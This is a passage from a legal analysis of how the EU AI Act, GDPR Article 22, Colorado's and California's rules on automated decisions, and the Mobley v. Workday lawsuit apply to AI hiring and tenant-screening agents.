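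The compliance deadline has also moved to December 2027 since the paper appeared in April 2026. Nannini and colleagues presented their conclusion as the legal position at the time, not a future risk. It is now better read as a list of what vendors of hiring agents must fix by the new deadline. It is also a legal argument that no regulator has yet had occasion to test.

### Does the Act regulate the wrong thing?

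Gardhouse and colleagues object more broadly that the Act governs artefacts, meaning separate models and systems that someone can assess and label. In their view, it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company in the chain has a fixed role. But they argue that an agent's risks depend more on its conduct, including what it does over weeks of work with particular tools and people.

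Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act already addresses the risks of agents in principle. Its definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy" and the possibility of adapting after release, so legislators had more than fixed products in mind. They also chose to regulate what systems do, so that they wouldn't need a new law for every new architecture.

Several duties also concern conduct. Risk management must continue throughout the system's life, and the vendor must monitor the agent after sale. Even Gardhouse and colleagues call Article 9 a partial corrective, though they note that it covers only risks the vendor can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. They are more positive about the separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Under the voluntary code that supports those rules, developers should test models with tools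 and in longer tasks, which is closer to how agents work.

The 2026 amendment, the European Union's Digital Omnibus, offers a little more support for this side. It created a list of technologies that outside assessment bodies can apply to examine, and the list includes "Agentic AI". Legislators evidently expect these bodies to assess agents within the existing system. But "Agentic AI" is only an entry in a list of codes, and most vendors of agents on the sensitive-use list will never need an outside body.

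The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. EU product law expects changes to come as separate events, while agents can change continuously. Nannini and colleagues themselves describe this as the deepest tension in the framework, but they think engineers can make an agent's changes visible enough for the law to handle. That seems plausible for one agent with a fixed set of tools, but less so for agents that find new tools and work with other companies' agents, because nobody has the full record.

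### How a customer becomes the vendor

Article 25 applies when someone further down the chain changes a product or its use. A deployer becomes the provider in law, with all the vendor duties above, if it does any of three things:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
3. It changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

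Suppose the vendor sells an agent only for scheduling, but the retailer connects it to a folder of CVs and asks it to rank them. The retailer is now the provider of a high-risk hiring system and has to document, test and assess software it didn't build. The vendor is no longer the provider of that system.

Drift makes the second case hard to apply because Article 25 assumes that somebody modifies the system. If an agent changes through its own memory, it is unclear whether the vendor modified it by including the memory, the retailer modified it by supplying the experiences, or neither did.

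The Omnibus set out more precisely what the original vendor must hand over. It must cooperate closely with the new provider and supply:

- technical documentation that is good enough to assess compliance;
- information about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

Vendors that fail to do this can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

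However, a vendor owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The Commission's draft guidelines encourage vendors of general-purpose agents to exclude high-risk uses. One well-written exclusion could therefore keep the agent out of the high-risk class and free the vendor from helping a customer who ignores it.

The exception is fair to the vendor. A company that sells a calendar tool shouldn't have to open up its software to every customer who decides to use it for hiring, and by giving a clear warning it also tells customers not to. But if the retailer ignores the warning, the legal duties fall on the retailer, which knows less about the software than the vendor, and the vendor can withhold its documents. The warning doesn't help the applicants, who will never see it.

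The exception may be weaker than it looks, because it appears in Article 25(2) and applies only to that paragraph. Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its AI systems, models, tools or components to specify, in a written agreement, the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A retailer that has become a provider could argue that the original vendor is now one of its suppliers. The vendor would reply that this reading makes the exception pointless. The text does not clearly settle the question.

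### Divided knowledge

Even when all the companies in the chain cooperate, none of them has complete information. The model developer can't predict every combination of tools vendors will attach to its model, so Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that risk management for agents can't be completed upstream and has to continue during deployment.

The Act is meant to move information down this chain. Developers of general-purpose models must give vendors enough for a "good understanding" of what a model can and cannot do. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a developer might report good results on many tasks and add a few general warnings. A vendor that wants to know how the model behaves after 200 steps in a recruitment database has few ways to insist on an answer. Article 25(4) should help by requiring a written agreement, but a small vendor will still have to negotiate with one of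 a few very large developers. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

Knowledge is also divided among regulators. If one company develops both the model and the hiring agent, the Commission's AI Office supervises both. If a separate vendor builds the agent, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. An investigation into one bad ranking could then involve two regulators and three companies. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, and only some of them enforce these rules.

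### Cost, postponement and missing standards

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses on the Act's list. The European Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital rules, as the law firm White & Case describes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The EU institutions seem to have disagreed mainly about how, not whether, to delay the duties. The Commission wanted the start date to depend on whether standards and other support were ready. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected that and chose fixed dates. Their negotiators reached a deal in May 2026. They argued that it would strengthen competitiveness and legal certainty while reducing compliance obligations, according to GRIP's *EU co-legislators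 reach provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

In the Omnibus, legislators justified the delay by saying that late standards and the slow creation of national authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected". They warned that keeping the old date could significantly increase costs, but gave no figures. They also made some duties easier for smaller companies, for example by letting them use a simplified form for technical documentation.

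These reasons support a delay more than weaker duties. A vendor that must build its own tests because no standard exists will pay more than one that can follow a published method. But better standards won't remove the objection that human oversight cancels much of what a business saves by using an agent. Supporters of the duties can answer that someone has to bear the losses from an agent's mistakes, and that the applicant is more likely to bear them without oversight.

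The technical standards turn broad requirements into specific tests. If a vendor follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised, regulators presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. According to Nannini and colleagues, only the standard on quality management had been through public consultation by early 2026. Those on risk management, oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, data and bias were still working drafts, planned to be finished in the last quarter of 2026. The risk management draft alone had more than 400 requests for reconsideration.

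Even when finished, the standards will probably not fully address agents' risks, according to a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, cited by Nannini and colleagues. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring products after sale. If it publishes on that date, vendors of hiring agents will have three months to use the guidance.

Fixed dates give vendors more certainty, but the duties will start even if the standards are late again. If a vendor has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption gives vendors of hiring agents a reason to release them before December 2027. Because the exemption depends on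 the agent's design, an agent might keep it even as its memory changes its behaviour.

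## Laws triggered by decisions about people: Colorado, California and data protection

The EU's AI Act makes a vendor classify its agent before selling it. Other laws impose duties only when somebody uses a system to decide something important about a person, such as whether to lend them money or rent them a home. Under these laws, the vendor's description of the product usually matters less than how much the system contributed to the decision. Europe, California and Colorado each set a different threshold for how much it must contribute before the duties apply.

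A landlord with several thousand flats might use an agent to screen tenants. The agent orders each applicant's credit report, reads their payslips, emails their previous landlords and recommends "accept" or "decline". A clerk then approves the recommendation, usually within seconds. If a law covers only decisions made without a human, the landlord will argue that the law does not apply because the clerk approves each one. A law that covers any agent with real influence on the decision may also apply to a landlord whose clerk checks every file carefully.

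### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

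In guidance they revised in 2018, European data protection authorities tried to stop organisations from getting around the word "solely" by putting a clerk at the end of the process. In their view, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A clerk who approves everything in seconds would probably fail that test.

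In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency only outlined its method, arguing that the details were a trade secret and that its customers made the actual decisions.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court reasoned that the applicant would otherwise have no effective protection. The lender could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would have no obligations under Article 22 because it had not formally made a decision.

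The ruling matters most for agents that one company runs and another relies on. If a screening company runs the agent and the landlord nearly always follows its recommendations, the screening company may legally be the one making the decision. But if the landlord runs the agent, the vendor may only be processing data on the landlord's instructions. The legal question is then whether the landlord's own decision was solely automated, so the clerk's role matters again. The court did not specify how often a customer must follow a score before the customer "draws strongly" on it.

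Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation can automate most decisions that significantly affect people if it offers safeguards such as human intervention on request. The stricter limits remain mainly for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", which is hard to judge when an agent has taken dozens of steps before a person sees the result. In October 2026 the Information Commission, the UK's data protection regulator, made enquiries into the testing of agents and issued a call for evidence on agentic AI. The call creates no duties, so for now a British landlord has to apply the general test of meaningful human involvement.

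### Colorado's 2024 law and its replacement

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it without ever putting it into practice. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, and legislators later postponed it to 30 June. Critics objected to its scope, the burden on businesses and the uncertainty about how to comply, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) cites the Trump administration's task force for challenging state AI laws in court as a likely reason for the repeal.

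The AI company xAI sued over the law in April 2026, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May and passed it on 12 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the changes to an earlier report by a bipartisan committee.

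Some law firms describe the change as a move from regulating "high-risk" systems to regulating decisions. That exaggerates the difference, because the 2024 law also defined a high-risk system by its part in a consequential decision. The larger change is in what vendors and deployers must do:

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | AI makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. | A system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision. |
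| **Vendor** | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Document the system. Report discrimination it discovers to the attorney general. | Tell deployers about intended uses, types of training data, known limits, monitoring and human review. Warn them of important updates. |
| **Deployer** | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact. Explain bad outcomes and offer an appeal. | Give notice before use. Explain bad outcomes within 30 days. Let people correct their data and ask for human review. |

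The old law was meant to prevent bad decisions, while the new one mostly helps people find out about them and challenge them. If the landlord's agent rejects most applicants from one neighbourhood, the new law doesn't require anyone to look for that pattern. Each rejected applicant would receive an explanation, but a single explanation would rarely reveal the pattern.

Ordinary discrimination law still applies. If a court finds unlawful discrimination, the Colorado General Assembly wants it to divide responsibility between the vendor and the deployer according to how much each is at fault. The statute also voids contract terms that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, which stops a large vendor from shifting that risk to its customers. In a separate federal lawsuit, a job applicant is trying to hold the software company Workday liable for discrimination in hiring.

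A vendor has duties under the new law only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the product for consequential decisions. If the landlord buys a general office agent and sets it up to screen tenants without telling the vendor, the vendor doesn't have to provide documentation. The landlord doesn't take on the vendor's duties either, because the statute exempts companies that develop a system only for internal use, so it seems that nobody would have to write the documentation. In the EU, a deployer that puts an ordinary agent to a high-risk use does take on the vendor's duties.

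The statute also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention, including identity verification. If the agent flags a genuine payslip as forged and the landlord turns the applicant away, the landlord could argue that the exclusion applies. The applicant could reply that a decision about a tenancy is a consequential decision whatever the reason for it. The text doesn't clearly settle the point.

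#### When the new law starts

The statute applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The law firms Skadden and Davis Polk say this depends on the attorney general finishing the required rules in time. The statute requires those rules by 1 January, but its section on the effective date does not include that condition.

xAI's lawsuit is a bigger source of doubt because it may delay enforcement. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October, although xAI had sued over the old law. The attorney general still prepared for a January start, publishing draft rules in August, revising them in October and holding a hearing on 26 October. Final rules do not appear to have come out as of early December, so businesses may get them only weeks before they must comply.

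### How much influence is enough in Colorado

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of "materially influences", the statute's threshold, which requires a factor to be more than trivial and to affect the outcome.

Under Standard 1, an output is trivial only if its effect on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". The agent's recommendation could therefore be more than trivial even if the applicant's references mattered more. Standard 2 is more lenient toward the landlord because an output can count as trivial if independent information played a significantly larger role. Whether the clerk understood the subject and had the authority to decide differently also matters under Standard 2.

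Both standards include the same presumption. The state will presume that a score, ranking or recommendation materially influenced a decision if:

- it concerned the person in question;
- the decision-maker saw it, or the system used it to filter what the decision-maker saw; and
- the final decision was consistent with it.

The landlord can rebut this presumption with evidence. Under Standard 2, it could show that the clerk independently reviewed substantial information, that it supported the outcome, and that the clerk had the knowledge and authority to decide on that basis. The law firm Seyfarth notes that either version could require organisations to keep evidence of independent human judgement.

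The filtering part of the presumption is especially useful when applied to agents, because an agent that gathers its own information decides what reaches the clerk. If it uses a score to show the clerk only 20 of 200 applications, the clerk may read those 20 carefully and still know nothing about the other 180.

The attorney general's revised draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2 but kept a version of the presumption, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The draft lets a business rebut the presumption by showing that it consistently applied a fixed cut-off, such as a minimum income.

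### What a rejected tenant could ask for

A Colorado landlord must tell applicants that it will use the agent before doing so, and a prominent public notice is enough. Applicants get more useful information after a rejection, when the landlord must explain the decision. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives detailed examples of what the explanation should contain. Telling someone that they didn't meet "internal standards" isn't enough. If a landlord charges a double deposit because software gave the tenant a property-damage risk score of 82 out of 100, the explanation must disclose the score and the data behind it.

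In that draft, a deployer breaks the law if it can't accurately explain the main reasons for the system's influence on the decision. This could be difficult for an agent that runs on a large language model. The model will produce a plausible explanation on request, but Reed and colleagues warn that it may have no connection with the truth. The landlord would be safer if the agent had to score each applicant on a few fixed criteria and keep the evidence for each score, but the agent would then lose some of the flexibility that makes it attractive.

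A rejected applicant can also ask for human review. The statute sets a higher standard for this reviewer than for the clerk who made the first decision. The reviewer must have training and the power to overrule the result, must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The August draft also bars the use of automated decision-making technology to help with the review. In its example, a company's software rejects a lease renewal because of past violations of the rental agreement, and the tenant shows that an investigation had cleared them of some of those violations. Running the software again would achieve nothing because it lacks that information, so a person has to look at the new evidence.

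The landlord must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft presumes that review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, and it treats the lost lease as such a case. It is less clear whether the presumption also applies to someone turned down for one of many available flats.

Timing may weaken this right. The landlord would have up to 45 days to complete the review and would have to suspend the rejection in the meantime "where possible". Keeping the flat empty for six weeks is expensive, but if the landlord lets it to someone else, the applicant may win the review and still not get the flat.

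### California's rules

California's regulations under its consumer privacy law cover "significant decisions", which are decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or health care. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, the same day Colorado's statute takes effect.

The California rules apply to fewer organisations than Colorado's, which have no size limit and also cover non-profits. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the California rules cover a business only if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A small landlord could therefore let an agent reject tenants with no human involved, and the California rules would not apply.

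California's rules also cover fewer uses, because they don't apply if a human reviewer understands the output, analyses it and can change the decision. The reviewer must meet all three conditions, so the rules still apply if a well-trained clerk with full authority to change the decision doesn't analyse the output.

When California's rules apply, they give people more control than Colorado's do. The landlord must explain how it will use the agent, and what the alternative is, before or when it collects an applicant's information. The applicant can then opt out and have the landlord decide another way, unless the landlord lets rejected applicants appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Some tools that only assess candidates for jobs or courses are also exempt from the opt-out requirement if they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate, but this exemption doesn't cover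 landlords.

Applicants also have a right of access, so they can ask what the agent was for, how it processed their information, what output it produced and how the landlord used it. Colorado provides similar information but no right to opt out in advance.

### The tenant-screening agent under each law

The table assumes that the landlord is large enough for California's rules and runs the agent itself. The Colorado column uses Standard 2.

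| What the clerk does | GDPR Article 22 | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing: the agent rejects the applicant itself** | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| **Approves "decline" in four seconds** | Probably covered, because the review is only nominal | Covered, because the clerk has analysed nothing | Covered |
| **Reads the whole file and agrees with "decline"** | Probably not covered | Not covered, if the clerk understands the output and can change it | Presumed covered, but the landlord can rebut this |
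| **Reads the whole file and rejects someone the agent would accept** | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The laws treat a clerk who approves in seconds more similarly than their wording suggests, but they differ in how anyone would find out about that clerk. A Californian landlord decides for itself whether its clerks are involved enough. If it wrongly concludes that they are, it sends no notice, and the applicant doesn't learn that an agent was involved or that they could opt out. In Colorado, a recommendation that matches the outcome is enough to raise the presumption, and the landlord has to produce evidence against it. The software's records would often be the decisive evidence, since a log of 100 approvals at four seconds each would be hard to explain.

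The laws differ most in how they treat a landlord whose clerk reads the whole file. California's duties do not apply to that landlord. Colorado's might not apply either, but only if other information played a significantly larger role in the decision than the agent's recommendation. It is difficult to prove how a person weighed information, especially if they saw the recommendation first. The landlord could make this easier by having the clerk record a decision before opening the recommendation, which Standard 1 lists as evidence of independence.

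### Cost

Business groups argue that Colorado's rules will cost too much and start too soon. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that groups from technology, banking and other industries asked the attorney general at the October hearing to reconsider the short deadline and possible conflicts with existing law. Crenshaw complains that the Department of Law published no figures on compliance costs, and asks that the first duties take effect at least twelve months after the rules are final. The Department has offered only a non-binding statement that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

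The complaint about timing is strong, because a landlord can't sensibly design its notices and train its reviewers before it knows what the rules require. The statute softens the problem by generally giving businesses 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. That provision expires in 2030.

The cost of individual notices is harder to judge. In one of the August draft's examples, an employer uses software to choose 10 of 87 applicants to interview and must notify the other 77. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act already required the employer to notify them because its software used consumer reports, and the draft lets it add the extra information to the same notice. Many landlords who order credit reports are in the same position, so much of the cost is for adding information to a notice they already send.

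A few requirements do look expensive. Crenshaw objects to one that makes deployers name every source of personal data, including the original source behind a data broker. A landlord may have no way to find out where its screening company's supplier got an old address. But an applicant who wants to correct a false eviction record needs to know who holds it, and a category such as "public records" wouldn't help much. It might work better to require the landlord to name its direct supplier and add a duty for that supplier to name its own.

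### Vagueness

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that Colorado's threshold is significantly lower than California's and so broad that it could disrupt routine business (CCIA, 2026). A company that operates in both states will have to assess the same agent twice and may get different answers.

Crenshaw objects mainly to the presumption, which in the Chamber's view confuses correlation with causation. If the agent recommends declining an applicant and a careful clerk independently reaches the same conclusion, the state still presumes that the agent influenced the decision. The more accurate the agent, the more often this will happen. Crenshaw adds that the presumption reduces the incentive to include human review.

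The objection is right about what the presumption measures, but the presumption can be rebutted. The landlord controls the clerk, the software and the records, and the applicant controls none of them. If the applicant had to prove that the recommendation affected the clerk, the law would rarely apply when a human was involved in the decision. A landlord whose clerks do read the files can rebut the presumption, though it will have to keep records that it might not otherwise keep. A landlord that fails to rebut it hasn't done anything wrong, but must give the applicant an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision.

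California's test is not obviously clearer than Colorado's. It doesn't specify how much analysis is enough, so it's unclear where the threshold falls between four seconds of review and reading the whole file. Colorado's rules at least include examples, and the Department of Law could add one about a clerk who works through a queue of recommendations.

### Easy avoidance

Critics on the other side worry that businesses can escape these laws by adding a person who does very little. The risk is greatest in California and under the GDPR, where real human involvement can remove the duties altogether. Reed and colleagues think organisations are responsible for preventing rubber-stamping through training and internal procedures. But a landlord, for example, has little reason to look for rubber-stamping if finding it would bring new legal duties.

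A regulator could ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as how long clerks spend on each file, how often they disagree with the agent and whether they open the documents. None of these is conclusive. A clerk might rarely disagree because the agent is usually right, and a landlord could tell its clerks to wait two minutes before clicking. A better check would be to insert files with deliberate errors and see whether the clerks notice.

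Colorado's lower threshold gives vendors less to gain from this kind of avoidance, but a vendor can still try redesigning the output. The statute excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, so the vendor could remove the word "decline" and have the agent write a one-paragraph summary instead. If the summary opens with two late payments and leaves out a glowing reference, the clerk will probably still decline the applicant. The Department of Law could argue that choosing which facts to present is an inference about the applicant, which would take the tool outside one of the exclusions. It would have to show this from the agent's records, because the summary may contain nothing false.

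Enforcement may be the weakest part of Colorado's approach. It depends entirely on the attorney general, and legislators gave the office $46,190 for the new law in the first year, assuming it would need less than half of one additional full-time employee.

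## Hiring software in court: Mobley v. Workday

The job applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* rely on discrimination laws that Congress passed decades before AI hiring software existed, not on new rules for automated decisions like those in Colorado and California. They argue that a software vendor can be liable for discriminatory rejections even though its customers do the hiring. A federal judge in San Francisco has let their main claims go ahead, but nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated.

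### The applicants and the software

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree, a background in finance and IT support, and a history of anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software handles applications for thousands of employers, and that every employer turned him down. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. According to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025), he complained in June 2021 to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination. He sued in February 2023.

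The lawsuit now concerns three features, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes from the court filings. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a job advert with those in an application and gives a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants a recruiter might want to reconsider. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data and reject people without human involvement.

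Workday replies that it sells a tool. In a 2025 court brief, it compared its customers to people who buy Microsoft Word, because they all get the same product and decide how to use it. Each employer chooses which features to switch on and can read every application. An employer can tell the software to reject anyone who won't relocate, and the software will then send the rejection email at any hour. Workday therefore argues that a rejection in the middle of the night doesn't show that AI made the decision.

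### Why a vendor can be an employer's agent

Mobley sued under three federal laws that cover discrimination by race, age and disability. They apply to employers and employment agencies and have no separate category for software vendors. The judge dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he hadn't shown that Workday was an employment agency (Law and the Workplace, 2024), but let him try again. In his new complaint, he also argued that Workday was the employers' agent. The EEOC supported vendor liability in a brief, according to Seyfarth.

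"Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or company that acts for someone else, as an estate agent does. The alleged agent is Workday, not its software. Candidate Skills Match is a program but probably not an AI agent, because it scores an application without planning or taking any further steps.

Judge Rita Lin accepted the new theory in July 2024, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Her reasoning had three steps:

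1. The three laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. Other federal courts had held that a company becomes such an agent when an employer delegates a traditional employer's function to it, such as hiring.
3. Mobley plausibly alleged that employers had delegated the rejection of applicants, and the choice of whom to advance, to Workday's tools.

Workday objected that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do and doesn't make the agents liable too. It relied on an appeals court ruling that individual supervisors are not liable under these laws. Lin replied that the appeals court had been protecting individuals with limited resources, whom their employers already control closely. Workday is a large company, and Mobley did not allege that its customers control it that closely.

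She also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers who use it don't. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be. The rejected applicants could still sue the employers over the tool's effects, but the company that deliberately built the filter would not be liable.

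Lin considered it irrelevant that software did the screening. She cited a 1982 case in which a court held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher retirement payments than women. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

### Why Workday was not an employment agency

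In the same ruling, Lin rejected the employment agency theory for good. The laws define an employment agency as one that regularly "procures" employees for employers or jobs for workers, and Lin read "procures" to mean "finds." Mobley found the vacancies himself, often on LinkedIn, and encountered Workday's software only when he clicked to apply, so the software was screening existing applicants rather than finding them.

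The distinction could matter more for AI agents than it did for Workday. A recruiting agent that searches the web for candidates and writes to them comes much closer to finding workers, so its vendor might count as an employment agency, a legal agent, or both.

### The line between hiring software and a spreadsheet

Lin accepted that many software vendors are not their customers' agents. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's vendor isn't liable, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. The same is true of an email provider whose customer sends rejections. According to Mobley, Workday's tools were different because they recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of just applying the employer's criteria.

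Under this test, whether software counts as more than a productivity tool depends more on the function an employer hands over than on how independently the software works. A simple scoring tool can make its vendor a legal agent, while an AI agent that books meeting rooms would not, even if it were highly autonomous.

General-purpose agents fall between Lin's examples. Suppose a manager gives an ordinary AI office assistant 500 CVs and asks for the ten best. Unlike a spreadsheet, the assistant has to work out what "best" means, so it takes part in the choice. But its vendor could argue that the employer bought a general tool and never delegated hiring to the vendor. Workday would have a harder time arguing this, because its website advertised software that automatically moves candidates forward or turns them down.

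### Suing as a group

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers those who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend hiring. The employer must also have seen the AI's result, or the software must have rejected the applicant automatically.

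Workday argued that the group had no members because its software doesn't recommend anyone. Lin answered that a "low" score from Candidate Skills Match could count as a refusal to recommend. She excluded people the software filtered only by criteria the employer chose, because in those cases Workday would be no different from a spreadsheet vendor.

Workday also challenged the applicants' own accounts. According to its brief, Mobley could document or recall only 20 of his unsuccessful applications through Workday, all four applicants who had joined him by then admitted applying for jobs they weren't qualified for, and one of those four had found a job through the software. Lin did not think this prevented a joint case, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which an applicant can suffer without being the best candidate. Qualifications could still affect how much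 money each person recovered.

Workday has given two similar figures for the number of applications involved, and they are easy to misreport. In its brief, it said that employers rejected around 1.1 billion applications using its software, which it worked out from Mobley's 2023 figures of 266 million applications and 24 million job offers. In its declaration, it said that customers *received* more than 1.1 billion applications between 2020 and 2024. Both figures count applications, not people, and include applicants under 40 and employers that never switched on the AI. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim.

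This decision was preliminary, and Mobley only had to meet a standard close to plausibility. The decision's only direct effect was to let the applicants notify others. In July 2025 the judge expanded the group to include people processed by AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought, according to AI Standard of Care's *Mobley v. Workday*.

### The rulings of 2026

In January 2026 Workday argued that federal age law lets only employees, not job applicants, sue over a practice that is neutral on its face but harms older people. Two federal appeals courts had already taken that view, according to HR Dive. Lin rejected the argument in March, though she dismissed some state and disability claims. The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order changed little. A higher court could still reverse Lin's ruling on the age law.

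On 29 May, a magistrate judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results in their work (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The data is protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. The ruling made it harder to find out whether the software is biased, because it covers the tests that would be most informative to the applicants.

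On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she did so because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. She also revived the disability claim of a woman with asthma who had survived cancer. HR Dive reports that the woman's new complaint linked her rejections to screening based on medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery.

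The applicants then asked to bring their race, sex, age and disability claims as class actions, which could cover millions of people. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group. If she does, the group's members would have to sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

Workday's filings contain its strongest factual arguments so far. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's claim that there is no evidence the AI ever scored most of the 15,000. Workday adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections. It also says that applicants describe the same result, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from the nearly 500 that had not.

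That last comparison is weak because most people would report rejection or silence whether the AI was on or off. On Mobley's figures, employers made about nine offers for every 100 applications in 2023. A useful comparison would measure how often older and younger applicants advanced at each group of employers. The missing ages are a more serious problem for the applicants, who have to prove a difference between age groups.

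| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Can a vendor be an employer's agent under these laws?** | Yes, in Lin's view. Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge, and Workday can appeal later. |
| **Did employers hand screening over to Workday?** | The applicants allege it and Workday denies it. |
| **Did the software disadvantage older, Black or disabled people?** | The applicants allege it. No court has found that it did. |
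| **Did Workday mean to discriminate?** | Lin dismissed this claim in 2024, but Mobley can ask to restore it if he finds evidence. |
| **Can the applicants sue together?** | Provisionally, on age. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. |

### What vendors and employers would have to do

Lin has not ordered Workday to test its products or keep particular records. The pressure on vendors comes from how people prove these cases. Applicants must identify a practice and show that it significantly disadvantages a protected group. The defendant can then try to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, according to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*. Applicants can still win if the defendant refused to use an alternative that worked as well and did less harm. Age cases are easier to defend because the defendant can rely on reasonable factors other than age.

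A vendor that expects such a lawsuit needs to know how its product treats different groups. Charles River Associates' *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (2025) recommends two kinds of test. The first randomly changes details such as race or gender in real past applications and checks whether the software's recommendations change. The second uses pairs of simulated applicants who match in everything relevant to the job. Either test could miss a tool that infers age from graduation year, unless the tester changes the graduation year too.

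The privilege ruling gives vendors a reason to run such tests through their lawyers. Vendors may look harder for problems if the results can't be used against them. But courts generally don't let a company rely on evidence it has withheld as privileged, so a vendor that wants to prove its product is fair will also need tests it is willing to disclose.

Records matter because, after three years of litigation, the two sides still disagree about whom the software scored. A vendor would need to record which features each employer had switched on, what result each applicant received, whether the employer saw it and which version of the software produced it.

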